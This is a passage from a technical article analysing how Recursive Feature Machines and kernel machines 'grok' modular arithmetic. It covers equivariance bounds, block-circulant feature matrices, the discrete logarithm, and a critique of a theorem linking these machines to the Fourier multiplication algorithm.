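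$$k = [a=a'] + [b=b'] + 2\,[a=a']\,[b=b'].$$

On unseen pairs the last term vanishes, which leaves the additive scores described earlier,

$$f_c(a,b) = u_c(a) + v_c(b),$$

where c is the answer and u_c(a) also includes the Gaussian kernel's constant.

Scores of this form cannot be right on the whole table. Add up the score of the correct answer over all p² cells. In row a, the correct answer a + b takes each value exactly once as b runs through the columns, and the same holds in each column, so

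$$\sum_{a,b} f_{a+b}(a,b) = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} u_c(a) + \sum_{b}\sum_{c} v_c(b).$$

The answer that is too high by one, a + b + 1, has the same total score, because it also takes every value once in each row and column. If the correct answer scored higher in every cell, its total would be larger, so at least one cell is wrong or tied.

This argument rules out perfection and not much more. Additive scores can be right on three quarters of the table. For p = 61, give each answer c the integer r_c between 30 and 90 that equals c modulo 61, and use the score

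$$2(a+b)\,r_c - r_c^2 = (a+b)^2 - (a+b-r_c)^2.$$

The left side is a function of a plus a function of b. The right side is highest for the r_c closest to the ordinary sum a + b, so the rule is correct whenever that sum lies between 30 and 90, which is true of 2,791 of the 3,721 cells. The argument is also about the whole table, while the kernel machine's scores are additive only on unseen cells. In principle, all the errors of an additive rule could fall on training cells, where the extra product term corrects them.

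The kernel machine does much worse than the best additive rule, because a score like the one above depends on the order of the numbers, and the one-hot encoding contains no order. The extreme case, in which the machine trains on 3,720 of the 3,721 cells modulo 61 and predicts the last one, has an exact solution. A standard identity for ridgeless regression gives the machine's score for each answer as y − α/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where y is the label of the missing cell i, and α and K⁻¹ come from a fit to the full table. For both kernels, the correct answer gets about −0.016 and each of the 60 wrong answers gets about +0.017, so the machine ranks the correct answer last.

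### What the failed fit still contains

The AGOP of such a poor predictor can still be useful, because the product terms that vanish on unseen pairs do affect the derivatives at the training pairs. With the quadratic kernel, as the first operand of a training cell (a, b) moves toward another value a′, the score of c changes at a rate of twice the weight of the cell (a′, b) for answer c. The derivative toward another second operand b′ is likewise twice the weight of (a, b′). Either derivative is zero if the corresponding cell is not in the training set.

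A training cell's weight is large for its own answer and small for other answers. The product of the two derivatives, summed over answers, is therefore large only if both neighbouring cells are in the training set and hold the same answer. In the table modulo 5 with nine blanks, the training cell (3, 4) contributes to the entry of G that links "first operand is 0" to "second operand is 1", because the cells (0, 4) and (3, 1) are both filled with 4. This entry makes (0, 4) and (3, 1) more similar in the next round, although they share no operand.

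A match requires a′ + b = a + b′, or equivalently a′ − b′ = a − b. In a random training set, every entry has roughly the same number of matches, so the first AGOP should contain at most a faint pattern, which further rounds must strengthen into the block-circulant features that Mallinar and colleagues observed.

### A lower bound for kernels fixed in advance

A theorem by Mohamadi and colleagues shows that the failure of the first fit is more general. It covers methods they call permutation-equivariant, which work the same way however the operands and answers are named. Ridgeless kernel regression is permutation-equivariant if k(Tx, Tx′) = k(x, x′) for every renaming T of the inputs.

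A version of the theorem in the appendix of their paper puts numbers on the bound. Averaged over training sets of n cells, the squared error over the whole table, as a share of the error of a predictor that always outputs zero, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{p} - \frac{n}{p^2}\,e^{2/(p-1)}.$$

With p = 61 and half of the table in training, the bound is 0.467. A ridgeless machine makes no error on its training cells, so all of this error falls on the unseen half. There, its error must be at least 93% of the zero predictor's. Giving every answer the same score of 1/61 would result in 98% of the zero predictor's error. The bound weakens as the training set grows, and no longer constrains the error at about 95% of the table.

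The proof is a dimension-counting argument. An equivariant method has the same average error on every renamed version of the addition table. For each possible answer, the predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions k(·, xᵢ), which do not depend on the labels. The renamed tables point in so many different directions that any fixed set of n functions can capture, on average, only a fraction of about n/p² of them.

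The theorem does not settle accuracy, so the additive-score calculation is more direct evidence that the first fit gives wrong answers. The theorem also depends on the kernel being fixed in advance. Equivariance alone does not rule out generalizing from a small share of the p² cells. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that training a two-layer network from independent random weights, by gradient descent or Adam, is also equivariant. Their other bounds show that such a network needs only on the order of p^(5/3) cells, up to logarithmic factors, once training has found weights that separate the right answer from the others by a wide enough margin.

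### Renaming the numbers in an RFM

An RFM that starts from the identity is also equivariant. Let P be the 2p × 2p permutation matrix that renames the operands, with one shuffle for a and another for b, so PᵀP = I. If the RFM is run once on the original inputs x and once on the renamed inputs Px, the second run's feature matrix at every iteration t is PMₜPᵀ, where Mₜ is the first run's.

This is true at the start, because PIPᵀ = I. If it is true in round t, then

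$$(Px)^\top (P M_t P^\top)(Px') = x^\top M_t\, x',$$

so the two runs have the same similarities and the same weights α, and the second predictor gives Px the scores that the first gives x. Its derivatives are those of the first run multiplied by P. Its AGOP is therefore PGPᵀ, whose square root is PG^(1/2)Pᵀ, and the claim is true in round t + 1. Renaming the answers only reorders the outputs, and since the AGOP sums over outputs, M does not change at all.

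The two runs therefore have the same test accuracy in every round. If the training cells correspond, an RFM that groks addition modulo 60 also groks multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 61, in the same round.

The proof requires only PᵀP = I, so it covers rotations of the input space as well as shuffles. A starting matrix that gave extra weight to neighbouring numbers, for instance, would break the equivariance. Beaglehole and colleagues consider rotation equivariance a weakness on ordinary data tables, where each column has its own meaning. Their version can also use kernels that are not rotation-invariant or keep only the diagonal of the AGOP.

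The lower bound, however, covers only the first fit. From the second round on, the kernel depends on the training labels through M₁, and the theorem no longer applies, whether Mₜ is taken as given or the whole loop is treated as the method. With Mₜ given, the kernel is fixed but no longer treats all renamings alike. The whole loop is equivariant, but the functions k(·, xᵢ; Mₜ) change with the labels, so the dimension count fails. The theorem therefore does not rule out a rise in an RFM's test accuracy once M has moved away from the identity.

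## The 2024 experiments on modular arithmetic

The lower bound does not rule out a rise in test accuracy, and Mallinar and colleagues reported one in a paper posted in July 2024 and presented a year later at the machine learning conference ICML. In their slides for the talk, they call it the first case of a non-neural model grokking modular arithmetic from data.

### Flat curves, then a jump

The main experiment covers addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. Mallinar and colleagues trained an RFM on a random part of each operation's table, with the power s fixed at 1/2. They used the quadratic kernel and the Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 2.5, and their curves for the quadratic kernel cover 30 rounds. Every fit to the training data is exact, so training accuracy is 100% and the training loss is numerically zero throughout.

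For about eight rounds, test accuracy stays near zero and the test loss (the squared error averaged over the 61 scores) stays at its high starting level. Then the loss drops and accuracy climbs to 100%. This happens for all four operations.

The paper's opening example is addition modulo 59, a table of 3,481 cells. The test loss began to fall around round 10, a few rounds before accuracy jumped to 100%.

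The RFM's curves have the same shape as those of the 2022 transformer, but the lengths of the delays are hard to compare. The RFM's delay was about ten rounds, each of which refits the whole predictor. The transformer needed roughly a thousand times as many steps to generalize as to memorize, but each optimization step changes the predictor only slightly.

The flat test loss could have hidden steady progress on the correct answer, because it averages the squared errors of 61 scores for each test cell. The correct answer's score should be 1 and the other 60 should be 0. If the correct answer's score rose from 0 to 0.3, its squared error would fall from 1 to 0.49. But if each of the other scores rose from 0 to 0.092 in the same rounds, their squared errors would add up to 0.51 and the average would stay about the same. Mallinar and colleagues checked for this by plotting the squared error of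 the correct answer's score alone. It stayed flat for the same eight rounds and then fell together with the total loss.

Tomàs and colleagues later repeated the result for all four operations, using both kernels on random halves of the data modulo 61, and again reached 100% test accuracy. Mallinar and Belkin co-wrote both papers, so this was not an independent check.

### Stripes in the feature matrix

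Mallinar and colleagues also plotted the feature matrix M round by round and saw stripes appear well before the test loss moved. The two measures they built to track this change, circulant deviation and AGOP alignment, need a discussion of their own. At the end of training on addition or subtraction, M has the form

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & C^\top \\ C & A \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = c_1 I + c_2 \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

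where I is the identity, 𝟏𝟏ᵀ is the matrix of all ones, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and C is circulant. The block A compares values of the same operand with each other, and C links values of one operand to values of the other. Mallinar and colleagues exclude degenerate choices of C such as the identity or the all-ones matrix. An invented example for p = 3, using the circulant matrix C from the first section, is

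$$M = \left(\begin{array}{ccc|ccc} 8 & 1 & 1 & 5 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 8 & 1 & 1 & 5 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 & 8 & 2 & 1 & 5 \\ \hline 5 & 1 & 2 & 8 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 5 & 1 & 1 & 8 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 5 & 1 & 1 & 8 \end{array}\right).$$

For p = 61, the matrix has 14,884 entries, but only 63 numbers determine all of them: c₁, c₂ and the 61 entries in one row of C.

The counting argument used earlier for the first AGOP partly explains both kinds of block. By that argument, an entry of the AGOP is large if many training cells have two neighbouring cells that are also in the training set and have the same answer as each other. For two different values a′ and a″ of the first operand, the neighbours to compare are (a′, b) and (a″, b), which never have the same answer because they are in the same column of the table. No off-diagonal entry of A stands out, so A has roughly one value on its diagonal and another everywhere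 else.

Under addition, a training cell (a, b) can contribute to the entry of M for first operand a′ and second operand b′ only if a − b = a′ − b′. These cells lie on one wrapped diagonal of the table, and the 61 entries of M with the same difference a′ − b′ share them. When a random half of the table is used for training, each diagonal has about 30 training cells, give or take 4. The two neighbours are both in the training set about a quarter of the time, so a diagonal with 35 training cells gives its entries 8.8 matches on average, and one with 26 gives them 6.5.

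Single entries on the same diagonal vary by about 2.4 matches either way, which is more than the difference between diagonals, so stripes are hard to see in the first round. But all 61 entries of a stripe share a shift in the same direction, which later rounds can strengthen. If the training set were the whole table, every diagonal would contain 61 cells, and there would be no initial difference for the stripes to grow from. By this count, the pattern in C begins with the chance choice of which cells to leave out of training. The experiments show that the loop amplifies the resulting differences instead of removing them, but counting matches does not explain why.

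The same argument gives Hankel blocks for subtraction. The neighbours have the same answer when a′ − b = a − b′, or equivalently a′ + b′ = a + b, so the entries that share their training cells lie on a wrapped anti-diagonal.

Mallinar and colleagues describe the AGOP that the RFM learns as full rank, whereas in most earlier problems where researchers used the AGOP, only a few input directions matter.

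### A different update rule

The stripes also appear with another formula in place of the AGOP. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, began with a fact about neural networks trained with weight decay of strength λ. At any point where the gradient of the training objective is zero, a weight matrix W that multiplies the inputs x₁, …, xₙ satisfies

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\nabla \ell_i)\, x_i^\top,$$

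where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to its input. The proof takes two lines: set the gradient with respect to W to zero and multiply from the left by Wᵀ. They then used the right-hand side to update the features of a kernel machine, averaging it geometrically with the previous round's matrix to keep the loop stable.

Both versions were trained on half of the addition table modulo 61 for 75 rounds. Both showed the delayed jump in test accuracy, reached 100%, and ended with block-circulant features. The stripes in those features differed, even though the two runs used the same training cells. The training set may supply the first faint pattern, but the update rule also affects which stripes grow.

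The two rules are more alike than the formulas suggest. For a kernel that depends only on xᵀMx′, such as the quadratic kernel, each rule sets the next M to the square root of a sum of the form

$$\sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}\,(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)\; M x_i x_j^\top M,$$

where αᵢ is the list of weights that the machine gives to training input i, one per answer. Only the factor ρᵢⱼ differs, and in both rules it measures how similar xᵢ and xⱼ are under the current M. At the end of a run modulo 61 that used the new rule, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found the two versions of ρ to be almost proportional (R² = 0.987). So this is evidence that the precise AGOP formula is not needed, from a rule that behaves much like it.

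### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

For multiplication and division, a plot of M shows the block structure but no visible pattern inside the blocks that link the operands. Stripes appear in those blocks once the rows and columns are in the right order.

The right order comes from the relabelling in the first section, which turned multiplication modulo 5 into addition by replacing each number with its exponent as a power of 2. A number g whose powers run through all the non-zero numbers modulo p, as those of 2 do here, is a generator. The discrete logarithm of h to base g is the exponent i for which gⁱ = h. Modulo 5 with g = 2:

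| Exponent i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁱ modulo 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Under multiplication, the two neighbours (a′, b) and (a, b′) hold the same answer when a′b = ab′, so for non-zero numbers the ratio a′/b′ has to equal a/b. An entry that links a′ to b′ should then depend only on the ratio a′/b′ modulo 5. Take invented values of 8, 1, 5 and 3 for the ratios 1, 2, 3 and 4. With rows and columns in the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, the block is the matrix on the left below. On the right is the same block with rows and columns in the order 2, 4, 3, 1 from the table:

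$$\begin{pmatrix} 8&5&1&3\\ 1&8&3&5\\ 5&3&8&1\\ 3&1&5&8 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 8&5&3&1\\ 1&8&5&3\\ 3&1&8&5\\ 5&3&1&8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, the entry for the pair (2, 3) moves to row 1, column 3, because 2 = 2¹ and 3 = 2³ modulo 5. Only the main diagonal is constant on the left, while on the right each row is the row above shifted cyclically one place to the right, so the block is circulant. If a′ = 2ⁱ and b′ = 2ʲ, where i and j are the new row and column numbers, then a′/b′ = 2ⁱ⁻ʲ, so an entry that depends only on the ratio depends only on i − j modulo 4.

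The number 3 is also a generator modulo 5. It gives the order 3, 4, 2, 1, and the first row of the block becomes (8, 1, 3, 5). The block is again circulant, with its stripes in a different order. Mallinar and colleagues prove that if a block is circulant in the order given by one generator, it is circulant in the order given by any other. By convention, they use the smallest generator, which is 2 for p = 61. They leave the row and column for 0 in place because all the entries there are zero.

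With this reordering, the matrices for multiplication and division modulo 61 have the same form as those for addition and subtraction. The reordering is done only for the plot, after training. An RFM that starts from the identity treats all labellings of the operands alike, so the matrices had to have this form for the non-zero numbers, at least if the 121 cells that involve a 0 don't affect the learning much.

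Mallinar and colleagues warn that someone who did not know that the non-zero numbers modulo a prime form a single cycle under multiplication would see no pattern in plots of the trained M, even though the machine has solved the task. Important features in other tasks may be just as hard to recognize if no similar mathematics is available.

### Kernels that start with circulant features

If the first fit lacks only good features, a kernel machine that starts with them should need no further rounds. Mallinar and colleagues tested this with random stripes. They drew the first column of C from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], filled in the other columns by shifting it, and set the diagonal blocks to A = I − 𝟏𝟏ᵀ/p. They then multiplied every input by the fourth root of the resulting matrix and fitted an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine once.

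The random matrix takes the place of the AGOP. Its fourth root mimics an RFM with s = 1/2, which takes one square root of the AGOP to get M and another to apply M to the inputs. With entries drawn from [0, 1], the random matrix has negative eigenvalues (for p = 61, the two largest in size are about +30 and −30), so it has no real fourth root. Mallinar and colleagues must have used some further convention, such as dropping the negative part, but it is unclear which.

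They compared a fixed kernel with random stripes to a full RFM at a range of training fractions, for addition and for multiplication (with the random blocks reordered by the discrete logarithm). The fixed kernel did better than the RFM, which had to learn its stripes. Random Hankel blocks also allowed ordinary kernel machines to generalize. They conclude that the task requires no structure beyond a generic circulant matrix, whatever the values on its stripes. This fits the finding that two update rules learn different stripes from the same data and both succeed.

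Both machines solve the same kind of regression at the end, so the comparison also suggests that the extra cells the RFM needs are roughly those it uses to find M. The random-circulant machine does not need this extra data because a circulant matrix already encodes the order of the numbers around the cycle. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which features are sufficient, but little evidence about how hard they are to find.

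A second experiment tested whether the imperfections in a half-trained M hold the machine back. Mallinar and colleagues ran an ordinary RFM with the Gaussian kernel on addition modulo 97 and saved M after each round. They then repaired a copy of each saved matrix:

1. Rescale rows and columns so that every diagonal entry is 1.
2. Replace both diagonal blocks with I − 𝟏𝟏ᵀ/p.
3. Take the first column of the lower left block, build an exactly circulant matrix from it, and use this matrix and its transpose as the off-diagonal blocks.

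For each repaired matrix, they solved the regression again and measured the test loss and accuracy. The repaired machine had a lower test loss than the unrepaired one at the same round, and it grokked earlier. The paper's main text describes enforcing circulant structure "throughout RFM iterations", but they never fed the repaired matrices back into the loop, so the experiment doesn't show whether repairing M during training would make the loop itself converge faster.

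The repair keeps 97 numbers from the off-diagonal blocks and arranges them in stripes, whether or not M had any. Since random stripes also solve the task, a column of pure noise might have done well too. The repair's success therefore does not prove that M contains the solution several rounds before the machine can use it. A control using a random column, scaled to match each round's M, would separate what the RFM had learned from what the repair added.

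### Two tasks at once

Language models learn many skills in one training run, so Mallinar and colleagues tested whether an RFM would grok two tasks at the same time or one after the other. They trained a Gaussian-kernel RFM on x + y and x² + y² modulo 61 together, using 80% of the pairs for each task as training data. An extra input coordinate was set to 0 for one task and 1 for the other, and both tasks used the same 61 outputs. The inputs therefore had 123 coordinates, and there were about 5,950 training examples.

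The combined test loss and accuracy changed in two sharp steps instead of one. When Mallinar and colleagues split the loss by task, they found that the RFM grokked x + y first and x² + y² later. (This is the order in the text of their appendix. The caption of the accompanying figure numbers the two tasks the other way round.)

The steps are easy to tell apart with only two tasks. If hundreds of tasks each jumped at a different round, their average could look like a smooth curve, and the jumps would be visible only in the results for individual tasks.

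However, the later jump may not involve the same kind of features. x² + y² stays the same when x or y changes sign, so (x, y), (−x, y), (x, −y) and (−x, −y) all have the same answer. With 80% of the pairs in training, a test pair of non-zero numbers has at least one of its three sign variants in the training set 99.2% of the time. A machine could get nearly all of this task right by learning to treat x and −x as the same number, without learning to add squares modulo 61. Mallinar and colleagues report the loss and accuracy for this run but not the feature matrix, so it is unclear which of these the RFM learned.

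### How much of the table the RFM needs

Mallinar and colleagues also varied the training fraction. They trained Gaussian-kernel RFMs on addition modulo 97 for 30 rounds, by which point the test loss and accuracy of every run had stopped changing. The final test accuracy rose steeply at a training fraction of about 25%, or about 2,350 of the 9,409 cells. The final test loss improved gradually as the training fraction grew.

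As in the linear regression of 2023, a threshold can turn a gradual loss curve into a steep accuracy curve. Here the right answer's score has to beat all 96 wrong ones. In this invented example, the wrong answers' scores scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and only the right answer's score changes:

| Score of the right answer | Test accuracy | Squared error, summed over 97 scores |
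|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 1.77 |
| 0.20 | 11% | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 1.52 |
| 0.30 | 88% | 1.45 |
| 0.40 | 99.7% | 1.32 |

Accuracy rises from zero to almost perfect while the error falls by only a quarter. The highest of 96 random scores is usually around 0.25, and accuracy jumps when the right answer's score passes that level.

Mallinar and colleagues accept that the jump in accuracy with more data may be a "mirage" produced by the choice of metric. They reject that explanation for the jump over training rounds, where the loss is also flat at first. Their case for sudden generalization in kernel machines therefore depends mainly on the training curves rather than the data threshold.

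## How block-circulant features compute modular sums

The 2024 experiments show that a kernel machine can generalize when its feature matrix has circulant blocks, with almost any values on the stripes, but not how the stripes help it add. Mallinar and colleagues argue that the machine carries out the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which earlier work had found in small transformers. Their theorem proves this only for a special case that differs considerably from what an RFM does.

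### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo p = 113 from 30% of the addition table. The network added numbers by adding angles, using a three-step algorithm. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p.

1. Turn a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and do the same for b.
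2. Combine the two points into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a+b−c)), and add the results over several frequencies.

The cosine in step 3 equals 1 when c is a + b modulo p and is smaller for every other c. Sums of p or more need no separate handling, because p steps on the circle make k full turns.

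A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the gap between the right answer and the best wrong ones is tiny. With p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the two best wrong answers score 0.998. Wrong answers that score close to 1 at one frequency mostly score much lower at another, so adding frequencies widens the gap. The transformer used five, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59.

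When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% improved performance slightly. Replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of five cosines reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Mallinar and colleagues write the same algorithm with the discrete Fourier transform F and use every frequency. For inputs x₁ and x₂ (the two halves of the input vector), the score of answer ℓ is

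$$y(\ell) = \sqrt{p}\,\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} (Fx_1)_k\,(Fx_2)_k\,\overline{(Fe_\ell)_k},$$

where e_ℓ is the one-hot list for ℓ and the bar is the complex conjugate. The three steps are to transform both operands, multiply the transforms entry by entry, and compare the product with the transform of each answer.

For 1 + 2 modulo 3, ω is −0.5 − 0.866i, ω² is −0.5 + 0.866i and ω³ is 1.

1. The transform of 1 is (1, ω, ω²)/√3. The transform of 2 is (1, ω², ω⁴)/√3, which is (1, ω², ω)/√3.
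2. Their entrywise product is (1, ω³, ω³)/3 = (1, 1, 1)/3.
3. For the answer 0, whose transform is (1, 1, 1)/√3, the score is √3 · 3 · (1/3)(1/√3) = 1. For the answers 1 and 2, the three terms are proportional to 1, −0.5 + 0.866i and −0.5 − 0.866i in some order. They add up to 0.

The output is (1, 0, 0), the one-hot list for 0.

Multiplication needs one more step, the discrete logarithm, which turns it into addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found this step in a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113. Under the Fourier transform for multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out. Earlier analyses had applied the transform for addition, which made such networks appear to use all frequencies in no clear pattern.

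### Why stripes bring equal sums together

A direct calculation shows how this algorithm can arise from a feature matrix with circulant blocks. Take the form that RFMs learn for addition, and write c(d) for the value on the stripe where column minus row equals d modulo p. For a test pair (a, b) and a training pair (a′, b′) that share no operand,

$$x^\top M x' = 2c_2 + c(u) + c(v), \qquad u = a-b', \quad v = a'-b.$$

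Since v − u = (a′ + b′) − (a + b), the two pairs have the same sum exactly when u = v, that is, when both stripe values come from the same stripe.

The quadratic kernel squares this expression, and the square contains the product 2c(u)c(v). This product is never negative when u = v, because it equals 2c(u)², but it can have either sign when u and v differ.

Suppose p = 5, c₂ = 0, and the stripes for d = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 have the invented values 0, 1, −2, −1, 2. For the test pair (2, 2), the similarity to (1, 3) is (2 + 2)² = 16. The similarity to (0, 4), which also has the right sum, is only (−1 − 1)² = 4, less than the 9 for (3, 3), whose sum is wrong. Averaged over all pairs that share no operand with (2, 2), the right answer is clearly ahead:

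| Answer held by the training pair | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to (2, 2) | 3.7 | 3 | 3 | 3.7 | 10 |

The Fourier algorithm appears in these averages. Fix an answer whose distance from the correct sum is s, and average c(u)c(v) over all p training pairs that hold it. The result is the average of c(u)c(u + s) over u, and a standard identity gives

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{u} c(u)\,c(u+s) = \sum_{k} |\hat c_k|^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k s}{p}\right),$$

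where ĉ_k measures how much of the wave with frequency k the stripe values contain. The right-hand side is step 3 of the algorithm, with the weight |ĉ_k|² on each frequency. The other terms of the square average out to the same amount for every answer. A random choice of stripes contains some of every wave, so almost any choice works.

The same formula accounts for the two degenerate blocks that Mallinar and colleagues exclude. If C is the all-ones matrix, c is constant and its only wave is k = 0, which is the same for every answer. If C is the identity, c(u)c(v) is non-zero only for u = v = 0, so the only training pair that helps is (b, a), and the machine can learn little more than that addition is commutative.

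The Gaussian kernel works similarly. The similarity it assigns to two pairs is a factor that depends only on the first pair, times a factor that depends only on the second, times exp(2c(u)/L) · exp(2c(v)/L), so it also contains a product that is larger on average when u = v.

This argument about averages does not prove that a kernel machine generalizes, because a real one is trained on only some cells of the table and solves for its weights instead of taking averages. Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that the implicit Fourier representation lets an RFM learn from part of the table, but the statement they prove is about the full table.

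### The theorem

Their Theorem 5.1 concerns subtraction. It trains a separate kernel machine for each answer ℓ, on all p² pairs, with the quadratic kernel and the feature matrix

$$M_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & C^\ell \\ (C^\ell)^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where C is the circulant matrix with first row (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and C^ℓ is its ℓ-th power. The theorem states that the p machines together are equivalent to the Fourier multiplication algorithm for subtraction.

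Multiplying a one-hot vector by C^ℓ only shifts it, so M_ℓ turns the pair (a, b) into (b − ℓ, a + ℓ). The similarity under M_ℓ between a test pair and the training pair (a, b) is therefore the number of operands the test pair shares with (b − ℓ, a + ℓ).

Let β(a, b) be the weight of the training pair that M_ℓ turns into (a, b). The machine's output for a pair is then

$$f_\ell(a,b) = \sum_{b'} \beta(a,b') + \sum_{a'} \beta(a',b) + 2\beta(a,b).$$

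This has to equal 1 on the cells where a − b = ℓ and 0 everywhere else. Each row and each column has exactly one such cell, which suggests trying weights of the form β = ½ + λ on those cells and λ on all the others. Every row and column then adds up to ½ + pλ, and the output is

$$f_\ell(a,b) = [a-b=\ell] + 1 + (2p+2)\lambda.$$

The last two terms have to cancel, so λ = −1/(2p + 2). For p = 3, the weights are 3/8 on the three cells with the correct difference and −1/8 on the other six. Each row and each column therefore sums to 1/8. For a cell with the correct difference, adding its row sum, its column sum and twice its weight gives 1/8 + 1/8 + 6/8 = 1. For any other cell, the total is 1/8 + 1/8 − 2/8 = 0.

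Reordering the columns of the similarity matrix K gives a matrix whose only eigenvalues are 2, p + 2 and 2p + 2, so K is invertible and no other weights fit the labels.

The paper prints the constant as −2/(2p + 2), which does not solve the paper's own equation. That value would make every score too low by 1 but would not change the order of the answers, and the next steps of the proof use the correct result.

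What remains is to write the output as a Fourier formula. For one-hot inputs, the machine computes x₁ᵀC^(−ℓ)x₂. Since C^(−ℓ) is circulant, the Fourier transform diagonalizes it, and

$$f_\ell(x) = \sqrt{p}\,\sum_{k} (Fx_1)_k\,(Fe_{-\ell})_k\,\overline{(Fx_2)_k}.$$

The index −ℓ is taken modulo p. The paper has p − ℓ − 1, which is off by one. For example, when computing 1 − 0 modulo 3, the printed index gives the score 1 to the answer 0, whereas −ℓ gives it to the correct answer, 1.

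### Inputs that are not one-hot

The Fourier formula also makes sense for inputs with arbitrary real entries, and there the kernel machine differs from it slightly. Expanding the quadratic kernel with the weights above gives

$$f_\ell(x) = \sum_{a-b=\ell} x_{1,a}\,x_{2,b} \;+\; \frac{\tfrac12\left(\|x_1\|^2+\|x_2\|^2\right) - \left(\sum_a x_{1,a}\right)\left(\sum_b x_{2,b}\right)}{p+1}.$$

The first term is the Fourier algorithm. The second is zero for one-hot inputs but not in general, and because it is the same for every ℓ, it never changes which answer scores highest.

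Mallinar and colleagues care about inputs outside the one-hot table because infinitely many functions agree on the table and differ elsewhere. They conclude that kernel machines and neural networks find the same solution outside the training domain, but this would follow only for a network that gives every frequency equal weight. For example, suppose p = 5, the first operand is a blend of 0.4 of "0", 0.35 of "2" and 0.25 of "3", and the second operand is 0. The top answer is 0 if the algorithm uses all frequencies, but 2 if it uses only k = 1, because 2 and 3 are adjacent on that circle and each raises the other's score. A transformer that uses five frequencies out of 56 could disagree with the kernel machine in the same way.

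### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not show generalization, because training on the whole table leaves no unseen pairs. Any machine that fits its training labels exactly would also be right on every cell.

The circulant matrices make no difference when the training set contains every pair, because M_ℓ only swaps the pairs with one another. The ordinary quadratic kernel, with M equal to the identity, therefore gives exactly the same predictor for all inputs, one-hot or not. That kernel's first fit fails on unseen cells, so the theorem does not distinguish features that generalize from no learned features at all.

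The matrices themselves are also unlike anything an RFM produces:

- An RFM learns one M for all answers, as Mallinar and colleagues point out, while the theorem gives each answer its own.
- M_ℓ has zeros all along its diagonal. A power of an AGOP has no negative eigenvalues, and such a matrix can have an all-zero diagonal only if it is zero everywhere. Half the eigenvalues of M_ℓ are −1.
- The swap (a, b) → (b − ℓ, a + ℓ) keeps the sum of the pair and changes its difference. Tomàs and colleagues list it among the relabellings that leave modular addition unchanged. The theorem uses it for subtraction, and uses Hankel blocks for addition. The counting argument for the first AGOP gives the opposite assignment, circulant for addition and Hankel for subtraction.

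*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) overstates the theorem, describing it as a proof that RFMs with Gaussian and quadratic kernels learn block-circulant features that implement the Fourier algorithm. The theorem does not involve the RFM loop or the Gaussian kernel. Mallinar and colleagues call the theorem supporting evidence, which is fairer, though the random-circulant experiments support their view much better.

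### A solution with four directions

The full algorithm uses every frequency, but Mallinar and colleagues construct a much smaller solution that uses only four directions of the 2p-dimensional input. It maps a and b to points on a circle at angles 2πa/p and 2πb/p, using two directions for each. It then multiplies the points as complex numbers, which adds their angles, and outputs the number whose point is closest to the product. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the angles 144° and 288° add to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the angle for 1.

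This is the Fourier algorithm with a single frequency. The output depends on the input only through four numbers, so the AGOP has rank 4. For multiplication, the construction replaces each nonzero input with its discrete logarithm and maps 0 to the centre of the circle.

RFMs do not find this solution. The diagonal block of a learned M has the form c₁I + c₂𝟏𝟏ᵀ, which has rank at least p − 1 if c₁ is nonzero. In that case, M also has rank at least p − 1, which is 60 for p = 61.

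Neural networks do not find the rank-4 solution either, but how far they are from it depends on the architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simple networks with one hidden layer use all the distinct frequencies, about p/2 of them because k and p − k describe the same wave. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained used three to eight. In the one with five frequencies, the map from the last hidden layer to the 113 outputs had a rank of about 10, two for each frequency. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similarly compact solution in recurrent networks. The claim that networks do not learn low-rank features holds for the one-hidden-layer networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained, but it is too strong for these transformers and recurrent networks.

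*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) helps explain how a network ends up with many frequencies. In its two-layer networks, each neuron settles on a single frequency that depends on its random starting weights, and the network combines the different frequencies of its neurons. An RFM has no neurons and starts from the identity matrix, which contains all waves equally, so its use of many frequencies needs another explanation. Mallinar and colleagues mention a parallel in parity functions, where a solution with one direction exists but the solutions of smallest norm use many.

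### Theory for linear RFMs

The proofs about RFMs themselves concern problems with few relevant directions. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) replaces the kernel machine with a linear model. A typical task is matrix completion, in which the model fills in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones, assuming the matrix has low rank.

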